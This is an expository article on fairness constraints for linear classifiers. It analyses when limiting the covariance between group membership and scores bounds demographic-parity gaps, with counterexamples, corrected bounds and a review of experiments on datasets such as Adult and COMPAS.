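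The limit applies to the difference between decision rates, but the four-fifths rule uses their ratio, which can fall below 80 per cent when the bank approves few people. Take equally large groups with $\sigma=1$ and average scores that differ by the full 0.20. With the cut-off halfway between the averages, the rates are 46 and 54 per cent, and their ratio of 85 per cent passes. If the bank approves only 10 per cent of the lower-scoring group, it approves 14 per cent of the other. The gap shrinks to 4 points, but the ratio drops to 72 per cent and fails. At a rate of 1 per cent for the lower-scoring group, the gap is 0.7 points and the ratio is 60 per cent. To pass at the 10 per cent rate, the bank would need a covariance threshold of about 0.033 instead of 0.05.

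Zafar and colleagues write that a precise mapping from the covariance to the p%-rule is hard to derive because it depends on the classifier and the dataset. Even in this simple case, working out the ratio requires knowing the group sizes, the spread of the scores and the position of the cut-off.

The assumption of equal bell curves holds if the features are jointly normal within each group, with the same variances and correlations in both. Every weighted sum of them is then normal with the same spread in each group. Real features include yes-or-no answers and skewed quantities such as capital gains, which are not normal. Adding up many weakly related features tends to bring the score's distribution closer to a bell curve, but it does not equalise the spreads.

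### Groups with different spreads

Suppose that, before the bank applies a cut-off, scores in both groups are normally distributed with an average of 0, but the standard deviation is 1 in one group and 3 in the other. This could happen if, for example, incomes varied more among men than among women. The covariance is then zero.

| Cut-off | Approved in the narrow group | Approved in the wide group | Wide minus narrow |
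|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84.1% | 63.1% | −21 points |
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 36.9% | 21 points |
| 2 | 2.3% | 25.2% | 23 points |

A selective bank favours the wide group, which has more people with very high scores, but a lenient bank favours the narrow group, because the wide group also has more people with very low scores. The gaps at cut-offs of −1 and 1 are equal and opposite, as they are for any pair of cut-offs equally far above and below zero, so the gaps across all cut-offs add up to zero. The groups look even more unequal when their decision rates are compared as a ratio. At a cut-off of 2, the narrow group's rate is only 9 per cent of the wide group's.

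Olfat and Aswani addressed this problem by also limiting the difference between the groups' score variances. If $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_0$ are the matrices of feature variances and covariances within each group, the score variances are $w^{\top}\Sigma_1 w$ and $w^{\top}\Sigma_0 w$, and the extra condition is

$$-s\le w^{\top}(\Sigma_1-\Sigma_0)\,w\le s.$$

One experiment used 200 artificial data points whose features varied differently in the two groups. With only the averages constrained, the groups' score distributions remained clearly distinguishable. Constraining the variances as well made the distributions almost identical.

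If scores are normally distributed in each group, matching their means and variances makes the two distributions identical. Other distributions can still differ in skew or in the weight of their tails. Matching variances also loses the main advantage of the covariance constraint, because the set of permitted weights is generally no longer convex. The variance condition is quadratic in the weights, and the variance is larger in group 1 along some directions and in group 0 along others. Olfat and Aswani solve a series of convex approximations, which leads to a local minimum.

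### Changing the cut-off or the scale

The covariance is zero in every row of the last table because it does not depend on the intercept. Lohaus and colleagues trained a linear classifier under the covariance constraint on 600 artificial data points with two features, then shifted its boundary without rotating it. The covariance stayed the same, but the parity gap changed. They also computed both for a grid of boundaries, and the covariance changed only with the slope, while the parity gap also changed with the intercept.

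This matters in practice because a bank may well adjust the intercept after training, when it has more or less money to lend. Suppose it trains the rule in the table with a cut-off of 0 and then halves its lending budget. If the groups were equally large, raising the cut-off to about 1.2 would reduce overall approvals from 50 per cent to roughly 23 per cent. The gap in approval rates would grow from zero to 23 points, while the covariance would still be zero. Training does not prevent such a gap either, because it sets the intercept to minimise the loss, with no penalty for the gap.

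The covariance can also be small because the scores are on a small scale. Dividing all the weights and the intercept by three leaves every decision the same but cuts the covariance to a third. In the sum over cut-offs, the gaps are as large as before but cover a range only a third as wide.

Shrinking the scores increases the loss, which depends on their size. A borrower who repaid adds 0.05 to the logistic loss with a score of 3, but 0.31 with a score of 1. Still, shrinking can meet the threshold with little more loss than training under the constraint. In the earlier bank example, training with $c=0.25$ changed the weights from $(1,1)$ to $(0.2,0.6)$ and added 0.4 to the loss. Dividing the original weights by three would have met the same threshold and added 0.44, and if the intercept had been divided by three as well, no decisions would have changed.

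Even the solver's solution lowers the covariance partly by shrinking the weight vector. The covariance fell by two thirds, from 0.75 to 0.25, but the vector's length also fell, from 1.41 to 0.63, so the covariance per unit of length fell by only a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40. For normal scores, the gap in decision rates depends on the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the spread within each group. If that spread is proportional to the vector's length, only the smaller drop narrows the gap.

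For the same reason, a threshold of 0.05 has no fixed meaning. If the groups are equally large and their scores follow bell curves of equal width, it limits the gap to 8 points when the standard deviation is 1, 24 points when it is one third, and 68 points when it is 0.1. Scores tend to be bunched together when the features predict the label poorly, so the same threshold can be much looser for a weak predictor than for a strong one. A threshold of zero avoids the scale problem because equal averages remain equal after any rescaling.

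### A few extreme scores can cancel a large gap

Zero covariance allows much larger gaps than the 23 points in the earlier table. Suppose 99 per cent of group 1 score +1 and the remaining 1 per cent score −99, so the average is $0.99\times 1-0.01\times 99=0$. In group 0, 99 per cent score −1 and 1 per cent score +99, so the average is also 0. The covariance is zero, yet the bank approves 99 per cent of group 1 and 1 per cent of group 0, a gap of 98 points.

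Making the exceptions rarer and more extreme brings the gap arbitrarily close to 100 points. If a share $\varepsilon$ of group 1 scores $-(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ and everyone else in the group scores +1, the average is still 0, and with a mirrored group 0 the gap is $1-2\varepsilon$. The covariance alone therefore cannot limit the parity gap, and any guarantee has to assume something about the distribution of the scores.

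Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, trace the error back to individual people. They define the surrogate gap as the true parity gap minus the value the surrogate gives for it. When the surrogate is the score itself, this is

$$\text{surrogate gap}=E[\mathbf{1}_{f>0}-f\mid z=1]-E[\mathbf{1}_{f>0}-f\mid z=0],$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{f>0}$ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. A person with a score of 1 adds no error, because the score and the decision are both 1. Someone with a score of 3 contributes −2, and someone with a score of −99 contributes 99. The further a person is from the cut-off on either side, the more that person distorts the result, though the errors can also cancel between the groups.

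Yao and colleagues found that in the Adult data and in COMPAS, a set of records on criminal defendants, more than 5 per cent of people had scores unusually far from the boundary, nearly all on the positive side. Each group's average score therefore depends a good deal on how far its highest scorers are above the boundary, even though they would get the same decision if they were just above it.

Extreme scores also make the covariance harder to estimate. In the mirrored example, the standard deviation of the scores within each group is about 10. With a sample of 1,000 people from each group, the estimated difference in average scores would typically be about 0.4 away from its true value of zero, but the estimated parity gap would be accurate to within about half a percentage point. Yao and colleagues note more generally that a surrogate with no upper or lower limit has no guaranteed limit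 on its variance.

Training can create such scores if the model is flexible enough. According to Lohaus and colleagues, a complex classifier under the constraint tends to change the scores of a few selected people by a large amount, which satisfies the constraint with little loss of accuracy and leaves most decisions unchanged. This is harder with a linear rule, because changing a weight changes the score of everyone with that feature, but it can still happen. Lohaus and colleagues trained constrained linear classifiers to predict from descriptions such as "Black Hair" whether celebrities in photographs were smiling. The difference in average scores was 0.02, but the parity gap was 0.21. Zafar and colleagues report a milder case with a curved boundary and artificial data, where a covariance threshold of zero still left decision rates of 45 and 37 per cent.

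### Do equal decision rates imply a small covariance?

Zafar and colleagues say that equal decision rates make the covariance approximately zero when the training set is large enough. *Fair Meta-Learning For Few-Shot Classification* (2020), which applies the covariance constraint to models that learn from a few examples, repeats this claim.

A decision rule can satisfy demographic parity and still have a nonzero covariance between group and score. Suppose half of group 0 score +1 and the other half −1, while half of group 1 score +3 and the other half −1. The bank approves applicants with positive scores, so it approves 50 per cent of each group and demographic parity holds. The average scores are 0 and 1, and with equally large groups the covariance is 0.25. With more data, the sample covariance would approach 0.25 rather than zero. Raising the top score in group 1 from 3 to 41 would raise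 the covariance to 5 without changing any decision.

If all scores lie between $-M$ and $M$, equal decision rates limit how far apart the two groups' average scores can be. Suppose the bank approves a share $r$ of each group. Group 1 has its highest possible average, $rM$, when everyone approved scores $M$ and everyone refused scores 0. Group 0 has its lowest possible average, about $-(1-r)M$, when everyone approved scores barely above 0 and everyone refused scores $-M$. The averages can therefore differ by almost $M$, half the range of the scores, even when the decision rates are identical.

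Equal decision rates imply zero covariance if scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal spread, because the averages must then be equal. The constraint also works well under these assumptions. With unequal spreads, the covariance can be nonzero even when decision rates are equal. Suppose one group's scores have an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other's have an average of −3 and a standard deviation of 3. The approval threshold of zero is one standard deviation above both averages, so the bank approves 15.9 per cent of each group. But the averages differ by 2, so with equally large groups the covariance is 0.5 in absolute value.

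Requiring zero covariance would do harm here, because the rule already satisfies demographic parity. If new weights raised the wide group's scores by 2 points and left everything else unchanged, both averages would be −1 and the covariance would be zero. But the decision rates would then be 15.9 and 36.9 per cent, as in the third row of the earlier table, a gap of 21 percentage points.

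## Can a limit on covariance be turned into a guarantee on decision rates?

A limit on the score covariance guarantees a small parity gap only if we also know something about the distribution of the scores. Researchers have proposed several conditions that would provide this guarantee. Some can be checked only by measuring the gap itself, and others replace the score with something closer to a yes-or-no decision, which makes the constraint non-convex. The problem persists in *Online Augmented Plug-in Inference for Multi-group Fair Prediction*, which penalises differences in average scores and notes that lowering the penalty need not lower the gap.

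### Adding a term for the distance between score and decision

Code an approval as +1 and a refusal as −1. A group with decision rate $r$ then has an average decision of $2r-1$, so the parity gap is half the difference between the groups' average decisions. The covariance constraint uses average scores instead, and for each person this introduces an error of $\text{sign}(f)-f$. The error is 0 for a score of 1 or −1, 0.9 for a score of 0.1, and −2 for a score of 3. With $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ as the groups' average scores, averaging the errors within each group gives

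$$|\text{DDP}|\le \tfrac12|\mu_1-\mu_0|+D,\qquad D=\tfrac12\sum_{g\in\{0,1\}}\Big|E[\text{sign}(f)-f\mid z=g]\Big|.$$

Donini and colleagues proposed such a condition in 2018 for people with favourable labels, and Lohaus and colleagues restated it for demographic parity.

The inequality is correct and sometimes exact, as in the earlier example with equal average scores, where the gap is 98 points and $D$ is 0.98. But it can also be loose. Suppose the scores in both groups follow the same bell curve, with an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. The bank approves 15.9 per cent of each group, so the gap is zero. The average decision in each group is −0.68, which differs from the average score by 0.32. $D$ is therefore 0.32, and the inequality allows a gap of 32 points. The two groups have identical errors, which would cancel if the inequality did not use their absolute values.

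Lohaus and colleagues object that the condition is of little practical use. Because $D$ depends on the decisions, a limit on it is not convex, and Donini and colleagues check it only after training, when one can compute the parity gap directly and doesn't need a bound. The condition would help if every rule of some type had a small $D$, but Lohaus and colleagues doubt that such a type exists. Linear rules with an intercept don't qualify, because a rule with weights of zero and an intercept of 0.01 approves everyone and has a covariance of zero but a $D$ of 0.99.

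Oneto, Donini and Pontil, in *General Fair Empirical Risk Minimization*, extend the approach to numerical outcomes and continuous sensitive attributes by dividing both into intervals. They require the sum of the true gaps to exceed the sum of the linear gaps by at most a small amount, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. They call this condition natural and easy to verify on data, and report that the amount was small in their experiments, but verifying it, again, requires computing the true gaps.

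### Bounding the decision with straight lines

Olfat and Aswani tried to derive a guarantee from the shape of the step function. If all scores lie between $-M$ and $M$, the decision, coded as 1 or 0, is never more than $1+f/M$ and never less than $f/M$. Using the upper line for group 1 and the lower line for group 0 gives

$$\text{DDP}\le 1+\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{M}.$$

To guarantee a gap of at most $\Delta$, one can require the right-hand side to be at most $\Delta$, which means $\mu_1-\mu_0\le M(\Delta-1)$. The same argument with the groups swapped gives the opposite limit, and together they have the form of the covariance constraint:

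$$-d\le\mu_1-\mu_0\le d,\qquad d=M(\Delta-1).$$

Olfat and Aswani point out that this is the constraint of Zafar and colleagues, derived in a new way. But whenever $\Delta$ is below 1, $d$ is negative and no rule can satisfy the limits. At $\Delta=1$, the limits require equal averages but guarantee only that the gap is at most 100 percentage points. Olfat and Aswani then treat $d$ as a free setting, which is reasonable in practice, but $d$ is then no longer tied to $\Delta$. They describe the relaxation as "fairly weak".

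Zhang and colleagues use curves instead of straight lines. They first rewrite the gap as the share of group 1 that the bank approves plus the share of group 0 that it refuses, minus 1:

$$\text{DDP}=P(f>0\mid z=1)+P(f<0\mid z=0)-1.$$

Both shares now have a positive sign, so a convex surrogate for each keeps the whole expression convex. Zhang and colleagues use a convex surrogate in the upper limit on the gap and a concave one in the lower limit, and both limits are then convex conditions on the weights. One of their pairs consists of the hinge functions $\max(f+1,0)$ and $\min(f,1)$:

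$$\begin{aligned}U&=E[\max(f+1,0)\mid z=1]+E[\max(1-f,0)\mid z=0]-1,\\ L&=E[\min(f,1)\mid z=1]+E[\min(-f,1)\mid z=0]-1.\end{aligned}$$

Their theorem also uses $R$, the largest gap that any rule using the same features could have. For the hinge pair, it reduces to

$$L+(1-R)\le\text{DDP}\le U-(1-R).$$

This guarantee needs no assumption about bell curves or extreme scores, but it is difficult to meet both limits at once. Since $\max(f+1,0)$ is never below $f+1$, $U$ is at least $1+\mu_1-\mu_0$. Similarly, $L$ is at most $\mu_1-\mu_0-1$. To guarantee a gap of at most $c$ in favour of group 1, group 1's average score must therefore be at least $R-c$ below group 0's. To guarantee a gap of at most $c$ in favour of group 0, group 1's average must be at least $R-c$ above group 0's. A rule can do both only if $c$ is at least $R$, and then every rule meets the limit anyway. In the Adult data, Zhang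 and colleagues put $R$ at 0.967, so the hinge pair cannot certify a limit of 5 percentage points, or even 90.

Lohaus and colleagues ran into this problem on their artificial data. With the hinge pair, they found no rule that satisfied both limits even when each allowed a gap of 1.13, although a gap can never exceed 1. They also found none with a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit of 1.95. The optimisation problem in Zhang and colleagues' paper adds a constant to the lower limit, whereas their own bound subtracts it. For the hinge pair on Adult, this difference in sign loosens the limit by about 1.9, so a rule that satisfies the limit as written has no guarantee in that direction.

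A rule reaches $R$ by approving exactly those people whose features make them at least as likely as the average person to belong to group 1. If $R$ is below the limit, no rule based on these features can violate the limit on that population, so training needs no fairness constraint. Zhang and colleagues describe a college that sees only whether an applicant's grades are high or low, where 51 per cent of men and 48 per cent of women have high grades. The college can admit everyone, no one, only those with high grades or only those with low grades, and the admission rates for men and women never differ by more than 3 points. $R$ is rarely this small for real data with many features. To get it down to 0.046 on Adult, Zhang and colleagues had to reduce every attribute to two values and shuffle the records of people's sex.

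### Matching the spread as well as the average

Groups with equal average scores can still differ in spread, so Olfat and Aswani also limit the difference between the groups' score variances, $w^{\top}(\Sigma_1-\Sigma_0)w$. This condition is not convex. For example, suppose there are two uncorrelated features. The first has a variance of 2 in group 1 and 1 in group 0, and the second has a variance of 1 in group 1 and 2 in group 0. The difference in score variances is then $w_1^2-w_2^2$. It is zero for weights of $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ but 1 at their midpoint, $(1,0)$, so a limit below 1 permits the first two rules and forbids their average.

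Olfat and Aswani's spectral support vector machine deals with this by using a spectral decomposition of $\Sigma_1-\Sigma_0$ to separate the directions in which group 1 varies more from those in which group 0 varies more. The difference in variances then becomes one convex function minus another, $w_1^2$ minus $w_2^2$ in the example. The algorithm starts from a support vector machine with only the covariance constraint. It then replaces the subtracted function with its tangent at the current weights, solves the resulting convex problem, and repeats from the new solution. If the current value of $w_2$ is 0.5, the tangent to $w_2^2$ is $w_2-0.25$, so the condition $w_1^2-w_2^2\le s$ becomes $w_1^2-w_2+0.25\le s$. A convex function is never below its tangent, so any weights that satisfy the new condition also satisfy the original one.

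One could also split the difference in variances into the two full variances, $w^{\top}\Sigma_1w$ and $w^{\top}\Sigma_0w$, which are convex too. Olfat and Aswani found that this gives weaker approximations. In the example, the tangent would then have to replace $w_1^2+2w_2^2$, which includes variance that both groups share and that cancels in the difference. They also tried a standard semidefinite relaxation, which keeps the problem convex by dropping a rank condition, but it did not consistently affect fairness or accuracy. Their final algorithm penalizes the difference in variances instead of strictly limiting it, so that every step has a solution. Their convergence theorem does not bound the remaining difference.

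Even exactly equal averages and variances would not guarantee equal decision rates. In the mirrored example, both groups have the same average score and a standard deviation of 9.95, yet their decision rates differ by 98 points. Averages and variances do give a guarantee when the bank is selective. By Cantelli's inequality, if a group's average score is $k$ standard deviations below the cut-off, at most $1/(1+k^2)$ of the group can be above it, whatever the shape of the distribution. If both groups average at least two standard deviations below the cut-off, neither decision rate exceeds 20 per cent, so the gap cannot exceed 20 points. At three standard deviations, the maximum gap is 10 points. The ratio of the rates can still be anything, so this bound does not ensure compliance with the four-fifths rule.

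### Replacing the score with a steep sigmoid

Yao and colleagues reduce the surrogate gap, the difference between the true parity gap and its surrogate, by replacing the score with a sigmoid, $\sigma(\beta f)=1/(1+e^{-\beta f})$, which rises from 0 to 1 and is steeper for larger $\beta$. With $\beta=1$, scores of 0.1 and 3 become 0.52 and 0.95. With $\beta=50$, they become 0.993 and practically 1, so a person the bank approves with a very high score counts barely more than one approved with a score of 0.1.

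Suppose the surrogate value is at least $1-\gamma$ for everyone the bank approves and at most $\gamma$ for everyone it refuses, and training keeps the difference between the groups' average surrogate values within $\varepsilon$. Yao and colleagues conclude that the parity gap is at most $\varepsilon/2+\gamma$. This is false for a sigmoid that runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the bank approves all of group 1, with surrogate values of 0.9, and refuses all of group 0, with surrogate values of 0.1. With $\gamma=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.8$, the formula gives a maximum gap of 0.5, but the actual gap is 1.

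The proof in their appendix assumes that the surrogate takes opposite values for opposite scores, which the sigmoid in the theorem does not do. The bound is correct for $2\sigma(\beta f)-1$, which has this property. That function runs from −1 to 1, so it turns a parity gap of 1 into a difference of about 2, which is why the bound includes a factor of one half.

A correct bound for the 0-to-1 sigmoid takes two lines. If the bank approves shares $r_1$ and $r_0$ of the groups, group 1's average surrogate value is at least $(1-\gamma)r_1$, and group 0's is at most $r_0+\gamma(1-r_0)$. The difference between the averages is therefore at least $(1-\gamma)(r_1-r_0)-\gamma$. Since it is also at most $\varepsilon$, and the same holds with the groups swapped,

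$$|\text{DDP}|\le\frac{\varepsilon+\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

*Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (Khatti, Robinson and Curtis, 2025) restates the theorem for surrogates between 0 and 1 with a limit of $\varepsilon+\gamma$. This limit is closer to the correct one but still slightly too small.

| $\varepsilon$ | $\gamma$ | Yao and colleagues | Khatti and colleagues | Correct limit on the gap |
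|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 50 points | 90 points | 100 points |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 12.5 points | 15 points | 16.7 points |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 3.5 points | 6 points | 6.1 points |

The correction to Khatti and colleagues' version hardly matters when the limit is strict and the sigmoid is steep. The assumption about $\gamma$ is a larger problem, because it requires that nobody score close to the cut-off. With $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.01$, every score must be at least 4.6 from zero, and even with $\beta=50$ it must be at least 0.09 from zero. Yao and colleagues observed that most people in their datasets are near the cut-off, so they also prove a version that allows exceptions. An exception's surrogate value can differ from the decision by up to 0.5, so if a fifth of each group are exceptions, they can add up to 20 percentage points to the gap.

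*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) instead makes an assumption about how densely scores cluster around the cut-off. For the parity gap, the argument runs as follows. Suppose that within a distance $\delta$ of the cut-off, the density of scores in each group is at most $K$. Replacing the decision with the sigmoid then changes the gap by at most

$$\frac{4K\ln 2}{\beta}+2e^{-\delta\beta}.$$

If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the density is below 0.4 everywhere. The second term then disappears, and the error is at most about $1.11/\beta$. This is 11 percentage points for $\beta=10$ and 2.2 points for $\beta=50$, so with $\beta=50$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$ the gap is at most about 7 points. Unlike the earlier bell-curve limits on covariance, this limit does not require the groups to have equal spreads, and it still holds when some scores are extreme.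 The paper applies its bound to a simplified version of its training loss and states that the bound does not cover the loss used in practice.

With these guarantees, the training problem is no longer convex. A steeper sigmoid also brings back the flat steps that made the parity gap hard to optimise. With $\beta=50$, the slope at a score of 1 is about $10^{-20}$, so training gets almost no information about how to move a person with that score across the cut-off. For this reason, Yao and colleagues warn against making the sigmoid too steep. Khatti and colleagues report no such difficulty with a factor of 50 and a solver designed for constrained problems. They also point out that Yao and colleagues used a penalty in their experiments, so nothing ensured that the surrogate stayed within any chosen $\varepsilon$. A strict constraint ensures this if the solver finds a rule that satisfies it.

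### Recalibrating the linear surrogate

Yao and colleagues have a second method, balanced surrogates, that can keep the score itself. It multiplies group 0's scores by a factor $\lambda$, chosen so that the surrogate equals the parity gap of the current rule:

$$\mu_1-\lambda\mu_0=\text{DDP},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda=\frac{\mu_1-\text{DDP}}{\mu_0}.$$

If the average scores are 1.0 and 0.8 and the gap is 0.4, $\lambda$ is 0.75. The computer then retrains the rule with this factor, measures the gap again, and updates $\lambda$, repeating these steps until $\lambda$ hardly changes. Yao and colleagues average each new $\lambda$ with the old one to prevent oscillation, and they return to the ordinary surrogate if $\lambda$ becomes zero or negative.

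With a linear rule, the surrogate is still linear in the weights and the intercept, so each round of training can remain convex. The intercept no longer drops out of the surrogate but enters it as $(1-\lambda)b$, so moving the cut-off now changes the surrogate. If the procedure converges, the surrogate equals the true gap on the training data, and limiting the surrogate also limits the gap. Yao and colleagues do not prove convergence, however, and say only that the procedure stops after a few rounds if the user chooses the averaging factor and the stopping threshold properly. Until it converges, $\lambda$ fits the rule from the previous round, not the one being trained.

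### A guarantee about the trade-off

Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, study when minimising a surrogate objective leads to the same decisions as minimising the real one, which combines prediction errors with a measure of unfairness at a fixed weight. They show that if the slopes of the surrogates at a score of zero meet certain conditions, a rule that comes close to minimising the surrogate objective also comes close to minimising the real one. The theorems concern rules that can assign any score to any combination of features, which linear rules generally cannot do.

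In that setting, the score covariance does surprisingly well. Take the logistic loss and add $\lambda$ times the covariance, where $\lambda$ is now a price. For people with given features, let $\eta$ be the probability that they repay and $q$ the probability that they belong to group 1, and let $p$ be group 1's share of the population. The best score satisfies $\sigma(f)=\eta-\lambda(q-p)$, so the bank approves them if

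$$\eta-\lambda(q-p)>\tfrac12.$$

The covariance penalty produces the same decisions as minimising the error rate plus $2\lambda p(1-p)$ times the parity gap, even though covariance and the parity gap are different quantities.

However, this objective keeps improving as the gap falls, even after the gap becomes negative, and a covariance of zero can correspond to a penalty weight that is far too high. Suppose the groups are equally large. In group 1, 40 per cent of people repay with probability 0.95 and the rest with probability 0.55, and in group 0 everyone repays with probability 0.45. Without a penalty, the bank approves all of group 1 and none of group 0. The covariance reaches zero at a penalty weight of about 0.28, with scores of 1.45 and −0.36 for the two parts of group 1 and 0.36 for group 0. The bank now approves 40 per cent of group 1 and all of group 0, so the gap has gone from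 100 percentage points to −60. Approving everyone would have closed the gap and reduced the error rate from 45 per cent to 42. A linear rule with two yes-or-no features can produce these scores, so the problem does not depend on unusually flexible rules.

### From the training records to new applicants

Even a perfect surrogate controls the gap only in the training records. The difference between that gap and the gap among all future applicants is sampling error, and it has nothing to do with the surrogate. Yao and colleagues separate the two:

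$$|\text{surrogate}-\text{DDP}|\le\underbrace{|\text{surrogate}-\text{DDP in the sample}|}_{\text{surrogate gap}}+\underbrace{|\text{DDP in the sample}-\text{DDP}|}_{\text{sampling error}}.$$

More data reduce the sampling error but not the surrogate gap. Yao and colleagues' bound on the sampling error depends on the total number of people, $N$, as if the parity gap were a single average. It is the difference between two averages, and the less precise one dominates. With $N_1$ and $N_0$ people in the groups, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, says that with probability at least $1-\alpha$ the sampling error is at most

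$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\ln\tfrac{2}{\alpha}\left(\tfrac1{N_1}+\tfrac1{N_0}\right)}.$$

Their separate bound on the variance of the sample gap, $\frac14(1/N_1+1/N_0)$, does use the group sizes. In the Bank Marketing records, another common test case, one age group has 39,210 people and the other has 1,978. At 95 per cent confidence, the formula with the total number gives a margin of 0.7 points, and the one with the group sizes gives 3.1 points.

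The next table shows the margins for a total of 10,000 people. The last two columns give the standard errors of the difference in average scores and of the covariance, assuming scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each group.

| People in the smaller group | 95% margin for the parity gap | Error in the difference of average scores | Error in the covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.7 points | 0.02 | 0.005 |
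| 1,000 | 4.5 points | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 14 points | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 43 points | 0.32 | 0.0003 |

As the smaller group shrinks, the difference between the groups' average scores becomes harder to estimate, but the covariance seems to become more precise. The covariance is that difference times $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the smaller group's share of the data, and $p(1-p)$ shrinks faster than the error in the difference grows. Someone who looks only at the covariance could therefore think that the constraint works best for the smallest groups.

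Yao and colleagues recommend balancing the groups before training. For a fixed total number of people, the margin is smallest when the groups are the same size. But duplicating records of the smaller group doesn't reduce the sampling error, because it adds no new people, and discarding records of the larger group increases it. If a bank with 100 people in one group and 9,900 in the other keeps only 100 of each, its margin grows from 14 points to 19.

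These margins hold for a rule that the bank chose without looking at the records. Training selects a rule with a small gap in the records, so that gap tends to be smaller than the one among new applicants. Oneto and colleagues allow for this with a bound that holds for every rule in a class at once. If the limit in the sample is slightly looser than the desired one, with high probability the trained rule has almost as small a loss as the best fair rule, and its unfairness exceeds the desired limit only by terms that shrink as each group grows. For linear rules with bounded weights and a suitably smooth loss, these terms fall at least as fast as one over the square root of the group's size. The result applies to the fairness measure used in the constraint, so with a linear measure it guarantees similar average scores among new applicants but not similar decision rates.

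*Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) bounds the same kind of error for demographic parity in terms of the imbalance between groups and how much the trained rule depends on the particular people in the sample. The bound uses people's features and group membership but not their labels, since demographic parity does not depend on who repaid.

A bank can avoid most of these assumptions by training on some of its records and measuring the gap on the rest. If the measured gap is zero, the bank needs about 1,480 people in each of two equal groups to be 95 per cent confident that the true gap is at most 5 points. If one group is very large, about 740 people in the other are enough. This guarantee holds only if the bank does not use these people's records to choose the threshold $c$ or to pick among trained rules, and if future applicants resemble them.

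## Does the constraint make decisions fairer in experiments?

In tests on people held out from training, constrained linear rules usually had a much smaller parity gap than unconstrained ones but made more mistakes. With flexible models, most of the gap often remained, and on one large dataset the constraint did little even for a linear rule. The main experiments date from 2017 to 2023 and reuse a handful of datasets. They are better evidence of how the constraint can fail than of how often it would fail in practice.

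### The first tests, on income and marketing records

Zafar and colleagues ran their 2017 experiments on two datasets. Adult covers 45,222 people, with sex as the sensitive attribute. Bank Marketing covers 41,188 bank clients, and the task is to predict who will subscribe to a term deposit. Its sensitive attribute is age, which separates clients aged 25 to 60 from a smaller group of younger and older clients. About 34 per cent of the smaller group subscribed, against 10 per cent of the others. Zafar and colleagues split each dataset at random five times, trained on 70 per cent of the records, tested on the other 30 per cent, and averaged the results.

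The experiments used logistic regressions and support vector machines trained with a series of covariance thresholds. In the training records, a lower covariance went with a higher p%-rule, and decision rates were equal across groups when the covariance was zero. Equal average scores do not generally imply equal decision rates, so this result depends on how scores were distributed in these two datasets.

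Zafar and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as often small, but on these datasets even a rule that ignores every difference between people can be accurate. A rule that answers "no" for everyone is right for about 75 per cent of the people in Adult and 89 per cent of those in Bank Marketing, and it has no parity gap. A constrained rule is useful only to the extent that it is more accurate than that.

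The experiments also included two older methods. Preferential sampling, which changes the mix of training records before ordinary training, never met the four-fifths rule. The regulariser of Kamishima and colleagues did about as well as the covariance constraint, slightly worse on Adult and slightly better on Bank Marketing.

With race as the sensitive attribute in the Adult dataset, the constraint made decision rates nearly equal for every group except "Other", which has only 353 people, or 0.8 per cent of the data. Zafar and colleagues attribute this to a poor estimate of the covariance. The measured decision rate for this group is also imprecise, because a 30 per cent test set contains only about 106 of its members. If the rule approves a fifth of them, the measured rate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

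### Six datasets and two kinds of model

Lohaus and colleagues ran a harder test in 2020. They set the threshold to zero, used six datasets, and repeated each experiment ten times with new random splits. Besides Adult and the celebrity photographs (CelebA), they used these four:

- Dutch, from the 2001 census of the Netherlands, where the task is to predict whether a person's occupation pays well and the sensitive attribute is sex.
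- COMPAS, where the task is to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years and the sensitive attribute is race.
- Communities and Crime, which describes 1,994 American communities. The task is to predict whether violent crime is above average, and the sensitive attribute is whether the share of white residents is above average.
- German Credit, with 1,000 loan applicants and sex as the sensitive attribute.

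They trained two models on each dataset, one linear and one with a radial basis function kernel. The kernel model scores people by how closely they resemble each of up to 1,000 people in the training data, so its decision boundary can curve around individuals. The table uses the figures from Lohaus and colleagues' supplement. The first number in each pair is the parity gap in percentage points, and the second is the error rate as a percentage.

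| Dataset | Error of a constant rule | Linear, no constraint | Linear, constrained | Flexible, no constraint | Flexible, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 48 | 25 / 16 | 21 / 16 | 20 / 15 | 17 / 15 |
| Adult | 24 | 25 / 19 | 0 / 24 | 21 / 18 | 20 / 18 |
| Dutch | 48 | 17 / 19 | 3 / 23 | 16 / 19 | 13 / 20 |
| COMPAS | 46 | 20 / 34 | 3 / 42 | 20 / 32 | 12 / 35 |
| Communities and Crime | 34 | 65 / 16 | 15 / 27 | 67 / 14 | 45 / 20 |
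| German Credit | 29 | 5 / 25 | 7 / 25 | 5 / 25 | 6 / 25 |

The linear result on Dutch is the clearest success. The gap fell by 14 points, the error rate rose by 4, and the rule was still far better than a constant one. On COMPAS the gap fell by 17 points, but the rule lost two thirds of its advantage over a constant rule. On Communities and Crime the constraint removed most of a very large gap but left 15 points of it.

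On CelebA, the constraint hardly changed anything, although a fairer linear rule existed. SearchFair, a method by Lohaus and colleagues that searches directly for a small parity gap, found a linear rule with a gap of 2 points and an error rate of 19 per cent. Under that rule, the groups' average scores differed by 0.42, nearly as much as the 0.51 without any constraint. A covariance threshold of zero excludes this rule and selects one with nearly equal average scores and a gap of 21 points.

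German Credit is the only dataset where the constrained rules had larger gaps than the unconstrained ones. The difference was 1 or 2 points, which could easily be due to chance with test sets of 300 people. Suppose 200 are men and 100 are women, and the rule would approve 80 per cent of each group in the long run. Chance alone would then produce a measured gap of about 4 points on average, so an experiment of this size can hardly show whether a constraint reduces a gap of 5 points.

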